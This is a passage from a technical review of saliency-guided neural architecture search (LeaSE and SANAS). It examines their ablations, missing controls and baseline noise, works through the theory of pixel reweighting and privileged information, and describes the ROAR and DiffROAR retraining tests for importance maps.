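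In SANAS, setting $\gamma$ to zero removes the validation loss of the weights that make the maps, and this also gave worse results than using both losses. Running the four stages separately, so that later ones could not influence earlier ones, gave an error of 18.05% on CIFAR-100 with DARTS, so more than half of the improvement over DARTS remained without the feedback that the method was built to provide. Merging the first three stages into one weighted objective gave 18.26%. Training the first set of weights and attacking it at the same time raised the error by 1.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. Hosseini and Xie say that this spoils the maps. If they are right, the method still had a CIFAR-100 error about 2.9 points below that of DARTS when it used spoiled maps.

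The most informative ablation in *Saliency-Aware Neural Architecture Search* changes how the map and the image are combined before they reach the second set of weights.

| Input to the second set of weights | CIFAR-100 error, DARTS (%) | CIFAR-100 error, P-DARTS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel × score | 16.4 | 15.2 |
| Pixel × absolute score | 16.8 | 15.4 |
| Image and map side by side | 17.9 | 16.4 |
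| Pixel + score | 20.3 | 17.7 |
| "No reweight" | 20.6 | 17.5 |

The last row seems to report the original DARTS and P-DARTS searches, because its errors and standard deviations are the same as theirs in the main results on both CIFAR datasets. Those searches have neither a second set of weights nor a second validation loss, so the row probably isn't the control needed to isolate the effect of the map. A proper control would keep the second set of weights and the second loss and remove only the map.

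The addition row comes closer. Adding a score of at most 0.03 hardly changes a pixel, so the second set of weights trains on nearly the original images while the rest of SANAS stays the same. The gain disappears, which is evidence against the idea that a second set of weights and a second validation loss are enough by themselves. But an image plus its adversarial perturbation is an adversarial example, built to mislead the network, and training on such images often lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. The addition row may therefore combine a benefit from the second validation loss with a drop in accuracy from the perturbations.

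The row for absolute scores suggests the opposite. If the attack pushes most absolute scores close to the limit, as derived above, multiplying by them mostly just dims the whole image, yet it kept about nine tenths of the gain. A small experiment that multiplies every pixel by 0.03 and runs SANAS as before would help to distinguish between these interpretations.

Using a different kind of map also made only a modest difference. Hosseini and Xie tried SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. With DARTS on CIFAR-100, the errors were 17.05% and 16.92%, so both kept around 85% of the improvement. With P-DARTS, both kept a little over 70%. This may be because any reasonable map identifies the useful pixels, or because the content of the map matters little.

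### Comparison with other uses of maps

SANAS did much better than three earlier methods that use importance maps in training: the explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues; CDEP, which penalises the contributions of features that people know to be irrelevant; and GMPGC, which encourages consistent Grad-CAM maps. Combined with DARTS on CIFAR-100, the earlier methods reached 20.05%, 19.53% and 19.08%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, they did worse than the unmodified search in 11 of 12 combinations.

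SANAS differs from the earlier methods in the design of its search as well as in its maps. As originally published, the earlier methods add a penalty to the loss of a single network, whereas SANAS adds a second set of weights and a second validation loss. Hosseini and Xie attribute the difference in results to the earlier methods' less reliable maps, but the search design may also contribute.

They also evaluated the maps themselves. Three undergraduates rated the plausibility of maps for 100 ImageNet images from 1 to 5. Maps from SANAS with DARTS averaged 3.93, compared with 3.30 for plain DARTS and at most 3.58 for the competing methods. In another test, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and the maps changed more and more. This shows that the maps depend on what the network has learned, as faithful maps must, but neither test measures whether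 the maps caused the gain in accuracy.

### The missing controls

None of these experiments included a control in which the second model received a map with no information about the image, such as a random map, a uniform map, or a map taken from a different image (a shuffled map). Some studies of shortcuts do include random maps as a control.

For SANAS the test would be simple, because its second set of weights can influence the architecture without going through the map. Testing LeaSE would take more care, because the audience's loss can reach the explainer only through the maps. A random map that did not depend on the explainer would cut this connection and turn LeaSE back into DARTS, so a worse result would be unsurprising. A fairer test would compute the explainer's map as usual, then rearrange its pixels in one fixed order before the multiplication. The gradient would still flow back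 to the explainer, but the scores would no longer match the pixels they were computed for. If the error still fell to about 16.4%, the location of the important pixels could not explain the improvement.

A third control would give P-DARTS alone as much computation as LeaSE with P-DARTS. The search used 0.3 GPU-days for P-DARTS alone and 1.0 with LeaSE, so the control could run the original search three times and keep the cell that performs best on the validation images.

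### Similar gains without any maps

Xie's group applied the same multi-level scheme to several other auxiliary tasks, using the same datasets and base searches. In *Learning by Passing Tests, with Application to Neural Architecture Search* (2020), a "tester" network picks difficult validation images, and the search looks for an architecture that does well on them. *Learning from Mistakes* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) is even closer to SANAS. It also trains two sets of network weights in one shared architecture, but it reweights whole images instead of pixels. Training images count for more if they resemble validation images that the first set of weights misclassified.

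| Auxiliary task | CIFAR-100, DARTS (%) | CIFAR-100, P-DARTS (%) | CIFAR-10, P-DARTS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 17.49 | 2.50 |
| Passing tests | 18.40 | 16.28 | 2.58 |
| Learning from mistakes | 17.65 | 15.69 | 2.46 |
| LeaSE (pixel maps) | 16.39 | 15.13 | 2.44 |

Learning from mistakes, which uses no pixel maps, achieved 70% of LeaSE's improvement with DARTS on CIFAR-100 and 76% with P-DARTS. The comparison is rough because Garg and colleagues made only three runs and measured similarity with a network pretrained on ImageNet, though training that network on CIFAR-100 alone raised the DARTS error only to 17.82%. The group also reported good results in three other papers. *Skillearn* (2020) presents a general framework for borrowing human learning techniques, *Interleaving Learning, with Application to Neural Architecture Search* (2021) alternates between datasets, and *Learning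 from Mistakes based on Class Weighting* (2021) gives weights to classes.

The pattern suggests that much of the benefit comes from adding a second training signal to the search, though not every signal helps. *Learning by Passing Tests, with Application to Neural Architecture Search* reports that when its tester chose images for difficulty alone, the P-DARTS error on CIFAR-100 was 18.12%, worse than with no tester. It suggests that such a tester picks outliers and mislabelled images. LeaSE has the lowest errors in the table, so the maps may contribute something that the other tasks lack. With P-DARTS, that contribution would be about half a percentage point.

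Regularisation of the search could explain a large part of the rest. A DARTS search that runs too long tends to fill its cells with identity connections, which have no weights and make a poor final network. Several methods prevent this without a second model. DARTS+, which stops the search early, had a CIFAR-100 error of 17.11% when Hosseini and Xie ran it, so early stopping alone would account for 3.5 of the 4.2 points that LeaSE gained over DARTS. An extra loss that pulls the architecture in a somewhat different direction might prevent the same failure, whatever the maps contain. SANAS gained least with PR-DARTS, a search that already has a regulariser, where the CIFAR-100 error fell only from 16.48% to 16.01%.

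LeaSE's gain over DARTS may also come partly from using a larger network. Hosseini and Xie write that LeaSE does not make models substantially larger, and they list 3.5 million weights for the DARTS network on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 million for LeaSE's. But *Learning by Passing Tests* lists 1.8 million for DARTS, even though it reports the same errors as they do for both versions of the baseline, including one that the group ran itself. If 1.8 million is right, LeaSE's network is twice as large as the DARTS network it beat. In the *Learning by Passing Tests* results, the error falls as the network grows, from 20.58% at 1.8 million weights to 19.47% at 2.1 million and 18.40% at 2.5 million. Size cannot explain LeaSE's gain over P-DARTS, though, since both networks in that comparison have 3.6 million weights.

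### Noise and unreliable baselines

Architecture-search results are hard to compare even when the experiments contain no mistakes. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five datasets. For each method, they used the same procedure to train eight architectures found by the search and eight drawn at random from the same search space. The searched architectures were rarely much better than the random ones. On CIFAR-100, the relative improvement over the average random architecture was 0.23% for DARTS and 1.20% for P-DARTS.

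They then fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space on CIFAR-10. The average error was 2.97%, the worst 3.82% and the best 2.44%, which is also the lowest error that LeaSE reports. This match does not make LeaSE equivalent to random choice, because its figure is an average over ten runs, whereas the random architecture was the best of 214, chosen after the results were known. But the random architectures differed by at most 1.4 points, while adding common tricks to the training procedure changed accuracy by more than three points in the same study.

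The random seed also affects how architectures rank. Yang and colleagues trained 32 random architectures twice, with different seeds, and the accuracies changed by 0.13 points on average. The rank correlation between the two rounds was only 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the number of cells changed the ranking about as much, which is a problem for methods that search with 8 cells and test with 20, as LeaSE and SANAS do.

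If results are normally distributed, an average difference of 0.13 points between two runs of one architecture implies a standard deviation of about 0.12. LeaSE's ten runs should vary at least that much, but its reported standard deviations on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 audience are between 0.02 and 0.04. Those values would make more sense as standard errors of a ten-run mean, though Hosseini and Xie call them standard deviations. Other papers report similarly small values.

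The significance tests for SANAS depend on similarly small standard deviations. They compare ten SANAS runs with the baseline's average, ignoring the baseline's own variation. For PR-DARTS on CIFAR-10, where SANAS reduced the error from 2.37% to 2.30%, the supplement gives a p-value of 0.0003. Including the reported variation of both methods, and assuming ten baseline runs, raises it only to about 0.0004. But if both methods had a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the p-value would be about 0.2, which is not significant.

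Differences between laboratories can be larger still. The published CIFAR-100 error of DARTS-, another variant of DARTS, is 17.51%, but Hosseini and Xie got 18.97% when they ran it ten times. *Learning by Passing Tests* also lists 18.97% and acknowledges that the group could not reach the published performance. This 1.46-point gap is nearly as large as LeaSE's gain with PC-DARTS. It matters most where the LeaSE paper copies its baseline from another source, as it does for P-DARTS. Hosseini and Xie ran the baselines themselves for PC-DARTS and the simpler first-order version of DARTS, and the gains on CIFAR-100 were still 1.8 and 3.7 points.

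Random baselines also vary between groups, and neither LeaSE nor SANAS includes one. On CIFAR-10, Garg and colleagues measured an error of 2.75% for randomly sampled architectures, which is practically the same as DARTS and 0.22 points lower than the average Yang and colleagues found. LeaSE's largest gain on CIFAR-10 is 0.24 points, about the same as that difference between groups, so the CIFAR-10 results are weak evidence for any mechanism. On CIFAR-100, Garg and colleagues' random architectures had an error of 21.37%, about five points higher than LeaSE's best result with DARTS. Variation between seeds can't account for a gap that large, so the CIFAR-100 results probably reflect a real improvement in the search, but the experiments don't isolate its cause.

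### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of LeaSE or SANAS, but recent work shows what a convincing one would involve. *MIDAS* (2026) introduces a new variant of DARTS and changes three of the usual search settings. It also tests plain DARTS with those settings to measure how much the settings alone contribute, and it lists the result of every seed. *LESS* (2026) treats an independently seeded search, not a retrained network, as the unit of replication. It first compares two versions of its method on 16 seeds, then repeats the comparison on eight new ones. *confopt* (2025) provides a common software library for implementing and evaluating gradient-based searches.

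Random search remains hard to beat in some settings. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), random and evolutionary search each won on three tasks, and the authors inferred that their search space contains many strong architectures. In *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026) conclude that methods like DARTS generally outperform methods that sample architectures. But they rely on results reported by earlier studies, so the problems with those baselines also affect their conclusion. Anyone rerunning SANAS would have to work from the equations and settings in the paper, because the original code is proprietary, and choose the starting perturbation, which the paper omits.

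## What does weighting the pixels change in what a model learns?

A linear audience that always receives the same map is simple enough to analyse exactly. All derivations and worked examples in this section that name no source, including those for this case, are this report's own and not published results.

### A linear audience with one fixed map

The audience multiplies each image $x$ by the map $m$ and adds up the pixels with its own weights $w$:

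$$s = \sum_j w_j\,(m_j x_j) = \sum_j v_j x_j, \qquad v_j = m_j w_j$$

The raw weight $w_j$ is the number that training adjusts. The effective weight $v_j$ measures how strongly the score responds to pixel $j$ of the original image. Gradient descent on a loss $L$ with step size $\eta$ changes the two by

$$\Delta w_j = -\eta\, m_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}, \qquad \Delta v_j = -\eta\, m_j^2\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j}$$

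A low score shrinks both the gradient that reaches a pixel's raw weight and the effect of that weight on the output. The model therefore learns 100 times more slowly from a pixel with a score of 0.1 than from a pixel with a score of 1.

Many training procedures also penalise large weights. In terms of the effective weights, the ordinary penalty becomes

$$\lambda \sum_j w_j^2 = \lambda \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{m_j^2}$$

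so using the pixel with a score of 0.1 costs 100 times as much.

As long as no score $m_j$ is zero, the map removes no information, because raw weights $v_j/m_j$ on the weighted image reproduce any linear classifier with weights $v_j$ on the original. If the data determine a single best classifier, an audience that trains to the end without a penalty will find it with or without the map. But image classifiers usually have more weights than training images, and many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Among these, gradient descent from zero with squared error finds the set with the smallest $\sum_j v_j^2/m_j^2$, so the map steers the audience toward classifiers that rely on pixels with high scores.

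### An object and a shortcut

Suppose an image has only two features, an object and a shortcut, and the explainer relies on them in the ratio 1 to 3, which gives the map (0.25, 0.75). If both features predict the label equally well, reweighting squares that ratio, so the audience's effective weights at first grow in the ratio $0.25^2$ to $0.75^2$, or 1 to 9.

The result depends on how the features are related. In the simplest case, they are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is their sum. If an audience starts from zero and minimises half the squared error in very small steps, its effective weights at time $t$ are $v_j(t) = 1 - e^{-m_j^2 t}$.

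| Time | Effective weight, object | Effective weight, shortcut | Raw weight, object | Raw weight, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 6.25 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.85 | 1.33 |
| End | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.33 |

On weighted test images, the preference for the shortcut fades, and the final model is the one that the audience would have learned without a map. On plain test images, the raw weights act directly on the features. The object's raw weight ends at 4 and the shortcut's at 1.33, a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of the object. This is because the audience raised the object's raw weight to make up for the low score the explainer gave it, and that score doesn't apply to plain images.

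This mismatch causes errors even when the test images come from the same source. If the features follow a normal distribution and the class is the sign of their sum, the final audience classifies every weighted image correctly but misclassifies about 15% of plain images. The mismatch can also help by accident. If the class depended only on the object at test time, the final audience's error on plain images would be about 10%, compared with 25% for an audience trained on plain images.

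In real training data, a shortcut is usually correlated with the object, and this changes the outcome. If the two features are identical in every training image, they always receive the same gradient, so the ratio of their effective weights stays at 1 to 9 throughout training. The target is now twice either feature, so the effective weights end up adding to 2, with 0.2 on the object and 1.8 on the shortcut. The raw weights are 0.8 and 2.4, so this audience favours the shortcut on plain images as well as weighted ones. Training on plain images would have divided the weight equally. A penalty also preserves some of the early preference for the shortcut. With uncorrelated features and the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, setting $\lambda$ to 0.1875 gives effective weights of 0.25 and 0.75 and raw weights of 1 and 1. Whether the audience favours the object or the shortcut on plain test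 images therefore depends on the correlation between them, the penalty and the length of training.

Negative scores, which appear in Hosseini and Xie's perturbation maps, make the mismatch worse. A score of −0.5 does not harm learning on weighted images, since $m_j^2$ is positive. But the audience must learn a raw weight of $-2v_j$ to get the effective weight $v_j$, so on plain images it gives that pixel's evidence the wrong sign.

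A uniform map also causes a problem, though a smaller one. If every score is 0.5, the audience's class scores double when it is given plain images instead of weighted ones (leaving aside any constant term). The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the softmax probabilities become more extreme, which raises the cross-entropy on misclassified images. LeaSE computes the audience's validation loss on plain images, so the loss would partly measure this change of scale.

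### Deep networks, optimisers and normalisation

With a fixed map, the factor $m_j^2$ also applies to the first layer of a network that has a separate weight for every pixel. But a convolutional network uses the same filter everywhere in the image, so the filter cannot compensate for a low score at one location. If the map is roughly constant across the filter's window, an update learned at location $p$ changes the response at location $q$ in proportion to $m_p m_q$. High-scoring regions then dominate what the filters learn. On plain images, a background region with a score of 0.2 is five times as strong as it was in training, and later layers may never have learned to ignore it.

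The effect also depends on the optimiser. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which roughly cancels one of the two factors of $m_j$, so the effective weights in the example would start at about 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 9.

If the pipeline normalises the weighted images by dividing each pixel by its standard deviation across the dataset, this exactly cancels a fixed map with positive scores. Dividing each whole image by a single number removes only the map's overall scale and keeps the pixels' relative weights.

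### Maps that differ from image to image

Explainers normally produce a new map for each image. The audience's score is then $\sum_j w_j\, m_j(x)\, x_j$, which is no longer linear in the image, so a linear audience can use some of the explainer's processing. It does not gain information about the label if the explainer computes the map from the image alone. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much knowing the image $X$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$. Processing the image cannot increase it:

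$$I(Y;\, M \odot X) \le I(Y;\, X) \quad \text{if } M \text{ is a function of } X$$

A map that depends on the label can add information. For an audience that receives both the image and the map,

$$I(Y;\, X, M) = I(Y;\, X) + I(Y;\, M \mid X)$$

and the last term is positive if the map reveals something about the label that the image does not. An extreme case is a set of pure noise images with labels chosen by coin flips. If the map brightens the left half for "cat" and the right half for "dog", the audience can reach 100% accuracy on weighted images and still be right only half the time on plain ones.

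Using the explainer's predicted class instead of the true label does not fully rule this out. LeaSE uses the predicted class, but its explainer has trained on the same images and their labels. If the explainer has memorised those labels, it will predict them, and its maps can then depend on labels that the images alone do not reveal. The inequality is only guaranteed to hold for images outside the explainer's training data.

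A map can still be useful when it adds no information. For example, an image might have two positions, each showing +1 or −1, and a marker showing which position holds the object. The label is the object's value, and the other position is clutter. If all eight combinations are equally likely, a linear classifier can get at most seven right, because the answer depends on the marker and the values in combination. If the explainer uses the marker to set the clutter to zero, the classifier can add the two positions and always be right. But if the same classifier then receives plain images, the positions cancel out whenever they disagree, and its expected accuracy falls to 75%, below the 87.5% it could have reached by training without maps.

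*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) argues that summary statistics computed from a dataset, such as means, can reduce the lowest error that a fixed architecture can achieve, even though they contain no new information. Importance maps may also contain information about the general rule for labelling images, rather than the label of one image. An explainer trained on a million photographs has learned something about which features matter, and its maps could transfer some of that to a model trained on only a few hundred labelled images.

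### How explanations can reduce the data needed

The most direct theory of this benefit concerns maps that act as targets or constraints. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat an explanation as a restriction on which models are acceptable, for example that a model's gradient must be close to the gradient of a reference model. A function $\phi(h,x)$ measures how badly model $h$ violates the restriction on image $x$. The learner has $n$ labelled images and $k$ images with explanations, which need no labels. It chooses the model with the lowest training error among those whose average violation is at most $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error on new images satisfies

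$$\mathrm{err}(h) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{M}(\tau-\varepsilon)} \mathrm{err}(g) + 2R_n\big(\mathcal{M}(\tau+\varepsilon)\big) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

$\mathcal{M}(\tau)$ is the set of models whose expected violation is at most $\tau$, so the first term is the error of the best model under a slightly stricter limit. $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on $n$ examples. The allowance $\varepsilon$ covers the uncertainty from having only $k$ explained images, and it shrinks as $k$ grows if the constraint can be learned from a sample.

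Without explanations, the error bound depends on the complexity of the whole set of models and the error of the best one. Requiring models to agree with the explanations lowers the complexity but may exclude the best model. Imperfect explanations can still improve the bound if they reduce the complexity by more than they increase the error.

For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculate the reduction. They assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, that the weights have length at most $B$, and that the angle between the model's weights and the reference weights is at most $\tau$. The usual complexity bound of $B/\sqrt n$ then becomes

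$$R_n \le \frac{B}{\sqrt n}\left(p\sin\tau + \frac{1-p}{2}\right), \qquad p = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

With 1,000 dimensions and an angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the factor in brackets is about 0.1, so the complexity term reaches a given value with about a hundredth of the labelled images. For the term to shrink as fast as $1/n$, the angle must shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, which means the explanation must become more accurate as the dataset grows.

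The result for two-layer networks is more restrictive. The model's gradient must be within $\tau$ of the reference gradient almost everywhere, and the inputs must reach every region in which the gradients take a different value. With $q$ hidden units and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most $B$, the new bound improves on the standard one only if $\tau < 2B/(3q)$. A wide network's gradient must therefore match the reference gradient very closely. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the condition on the inputs may also fail.

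In their experiments, explanations helped most when labels were scarce. On linear regression, with exact gradients of the target function, both methods that used explanations did much better than methods without them. On two text datasets, the gradients came from a rough heuristic, such as whether a review contained the word "delicious", but their main method still beat the alternatives in most settings.

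Their theorem does not cover reweighting, but a similar argument does. A linear model trained on $n$ images $x_i$, each weighted by a map $m_i$, has complexity at most $\frac{B}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \lVert m_i \odot x_i\rVert^2}$ if its raw weights have length at most $B$. Suppose a fixed map gives a tenth of the pixels a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0.1, and all pixels are equally bright on average. The bound falls to 33% of its usual value. If a good classifier depends only on the highlighted pixels, this corresponds to needing about a ninth as many labelled images. If it depends equally on all the pixels, the raw weights must be about 9.5 times as long, and the bound corresponds to needing about ten times as many images. Both figures assume that the test images are weighted too.

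### When the map is missing at test time

If the model being trained receives plain images at test time, the maps are privileged information, meaning information available only for the training examples. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives a teacher's explanation as an example. Such information could greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. With $n$ examples, the extra error of ordinary training can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$ on hard problems, but it shrinks like $1/n$ on easy ones. Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples at the fast rate reduce the extra error as much as a million at the slow rate.

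Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, gave conditions for getting the fast rate on a hard problem. Their method trains a classifier $h$ on the ordinary inputs and a "correcting function" on the privileged information, which estimates how large the classifier's loss should be on each example. The learner can then avoid fitting examples that even the best classifier would get wrong. For enough examples, their bound is

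$$R(\hat h) \le R(h^*) + \frac{CKD}{n}\left(V \ln\frac{n}{V D^2} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the expected loss, $h^*$ is the best available classifier, $V$ is the combined capacity of the classifiers and correcting functions, $D$ measures how different two nearly equally good solutions can be, and $C$ and $K$ are constants. The most demanding condition is that some correcting function must match the loss of the best classifier on every possible example. For importance maps, this would mean that a map shows exactly how hard its image is. Nothing in the way explainers compute maps guarantees that, and the method never multiplies the image by the map.

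The proof also contained an error. Pechyony and Vapnik claimed that the combined capacity of the classifiers and the correcting functions equals the sum of their separate capacities. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of functions can label in every possible way. In *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, Sharoni and Sabato (2023) constructed two sets of functions with capacity $d$ each and a combined capacity of $3d$. For right-or-wrong losses, they proved a corrected upper limit of about $13.77(d+d^*+1)$, where $d$ is the classifiers' capacity and $d^*$ the correcting functions'. Since this limit is still proportional to the sum, the correction should change the constants in the bound but not the $1/n$ rate.

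Their second, more damaging result is that, in the worst case, this method's guarantee can match that of ordinary training only if $d^*$ is at most about $2.25d$. A linear function of a map with one score per pixel would stay within that limit, but a deep network that reads the maps might not. Their condition for an improvement also never holds when ordinary training reaches zero training error, as it often does for large image classifiers.

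*Deep Learning under Privileged Information Using Heteroscedastic Dropout* (2018) uses privileged information to control how much random noise the network receives during training, and proves a $1/n$ rate for convolutional networks. The proof relies on structural assumptions and does not show that gradient descent finds the required solution. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (2024), Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues object that the proof assumes an arbitrarily small limit on the model's variance, which nobody has verified.

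### Shared maps, individual maps and more data

Simulations in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) suggest that a map shared by all examples is much easier to learn from than maps that differ between examples. Each example had 50 features, of which only three determined the label. A teacher trained on those three alone, and a linear student that used all 50 learned from the teacher's predictions on 200 examples. When the same three features mattered in every example, learning from the teacher raised the student's accuracy from 89% to 97%. When a different random three mattered in each example, it raised accuracy only from 55% to 56%, although the teacher reached 96%.

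Individual maps of photographs resemble the second simulation, but the simulation is a harsher test than real image classification. Its relevant features were random, so the student could not identify them from the input, whereas an object's location is usually visible in a photograph. A linear student also could not have represented the rule.

Provodin and colleagues report that the benefit of the shared features disappears with more data in the simulation with three fixed features. In a companion simulation, the teacher knew each example's exact distance from the boundary between the classes. With 200 examples, the student reached 95%, compared with 87% for ordinary training. The gap was one point with 1,000 examples and zero with 2,000. On four real tabular datasets, neither of the two methods they tested beat ordinary training, even though teachers with access to the privileged information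 did better on all four. In a synthetic regression, one of the methods performed just as well when zeros replaced the privileged information, so its faster learning came from its architecture.

The newest theory separates the value of privileged information from the loss that comes with removing it. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, compare error bounds for models that always have the extra information, models that never have it, and models that lose it after training. They start from a prior, a distribution over models chosen before seeing the data. $Z^*$ and $Z$ are the averages of $e^{-\lambda \times \text{training error}}$ over that prior with and without the information, and $\lambda$ controls how much training error counts. Training with the information gives a better bound after its removal if

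$$\log Z^* - \log Z > \lambda D_T$$

where $D_T$ is the average rise in training error when the trained models lose the information. For reweighting, this is the rise when the audience switches from weighted to plain training images. In the two-feature example it was about 15 percentage points, which would use up a large part of any benefit.

The result requires a bounded loss, a prior that does not depend on the data, and a fixed rule for removing the information. It compares upper bounds, so a better bound does not guarantee a lower error. Bokov and colleagues also assume that the privileged information does not depend on the learner. This holds for a fixed explainer but not for LeaSE, where the audience's loss changes the explainer. In Bokov and colleagues' tests on small synthetic problems, the difference between the two logarithms correlated closely with the real gain (0.91 in one case).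 Those tests used unbounded losses, to which the bounds do not strictly apply, and removing the information left the models' parameters unchanged.

Training on plain and masked images together is a practical way to reduce the mismatch. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, alternate between two steps. The first trains the whole network on plain images and their labels. The second adjusts one intermediate layer so that an image's features resemble those of a copy with everything outside an expert's mask deleted. The finished network needs no mask. They trained networks to tell whether triangles pointed up or down and tested them on pentagons cut from the triangles. With 50 training images, accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. In a second task, distinguishing drawings of foxes and cats by the shape of their heads, the gain on a similar test shrank from 19 points with 50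 training images to 7 with 1,000. The gain disappeared when nine tenths of the 1,000 images belonged to one class. These results support the idea that explanations help most when data are scarce, but the masks came from people who knew the right rule, and an explainer may not have learned it.

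## Does a new model learn from the highlighted pixels or from the map itself?

In a retraining test, researchers delete pixels according to an importance map and train a new network on what is left. If the network classifies the masked images well, it may have learned from the remaining pixels or from the outline of the deleted area, which the explainer's prediction helped to shape. The test measures the two effects together.

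### Deleting pixels and training again

The best-known retraining test is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Earlier deletion tests, such as the one by Petsiuk and colleagues, gave images with deleted pixels to the original classifier. Its accuracy can fall because the deleted pixels mattered or because it was not trained on such images. The second effect is large. Deleting 90% of the pixels at random cut the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images with pixels deleted in the same way reached 63.5%.

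ROAR ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their importance scores, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trains a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images. It then measures accuracy on the altered test images, averaged over five runs. Lower accuracy suggests a better map, because it implies that the deleted pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace. Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges without a classifier, as controls. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and deletes the rest.

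The table combines the two tests at their most extreme settings, where only a tenth of the pixels remain. SmoothGrad here averages the gradients from 15 noisy copies of each image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. With all the pixels, the networks reach 84.5% accuracy on Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and 66.7% on Birdsnap (bird species).

| Accuracy (%), pixels ranked by | Food-101, top tenth kept | Food-101, bottom tenth kept | Birdsnap, top tenth kept | Birdsnap, bottom tenth kept |
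|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.1 | 68.4 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Sobel filter | 69.1 | 69.6 | 44.8 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 78.8 | 78.4 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.3 | 83.1 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| VarGrad | 74.2 | 15.7 | 55.0 | 9.2 |

The "bottom tenth" columns show the ROAR results with 90% of pixels deleted. Gradients and SmoothGrad do worse there than random rankings, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that several popular methods are no better than random. Only VarGrad and a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging were clearly better.

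The SmoothGrad row is odd because the new network does almost as well with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels as it does with the whole image. This is partly because the ranking used signed scores, so the "least important" pixels are those with the most negative gradients, which may matter just as much. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, all three became slightly better than random. But the sign does not explain why keeping only a tenth of the pixels lowers accuracy so little, when keeping a random tenth lowers it by 16 points on Food-101 and 29 on Birdsnap. Later work showed that the outline of the deleted pixels could explain this.

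The test that keeps the top pixels is more relevant to training an audience than ROAR is, and the two can give different results. On ImageNet, deleting VarGrad's top 90% of pixels lowered accuracy to 10.4%, by far the best ROAR result in this comparison. But a network trained on only VarGrad's top 10% reached 53.4%, ten points less than with a random 10%. VarGrad tends to select whole objects, while random pixels sample the entire scene, so the pixels whose removal lowers accuracy most are not always the best ones to train on.

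ROAR is also known to miss redundant features, because if two features duplicate each other, deleting one doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy. And because the retrained network is not the one that produced the map, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which need not be what the original network relied on. This is a real weakness in a test of faithfulness, but it makes ROAR close to a test of whether one model's maps can help train another.

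ROAR gives smooth maps an unfair advantage. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, deleting up to 70% of the pixels, as selected by integrated gradients or either of two other methods, did not lower accuracy, and that smoothing the paper's own map improved its score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the effect of smoothing systematically on three datasets. A Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring a map cannot add information about the model, since it uses only the map.

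The reason seems to be how the deleted pixels are arranged. When Song and colleagues randomly deleted half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy was 71% if the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed one rectangle. A network can fill in a scattered pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large hole. Neither kind of deletion involved a model, so the 43-point gap can't be due to the quality of an explanation.

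### Top pixels against bottom pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, turned the comparison in the table into a measure called DiffROAR. It trains one new network on the top $k$ per cent of pixels and another on the bottom $k$ per cent, sets all other pixels to zero, and subtracts:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

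A random ranking should score zero, and a negative score means that the lowest-ranked pixels are more useful than the highest-ranked ones. On this measure, SmoothGrad would score about 0.2 points on Food-101 and VarGrad almost 59.

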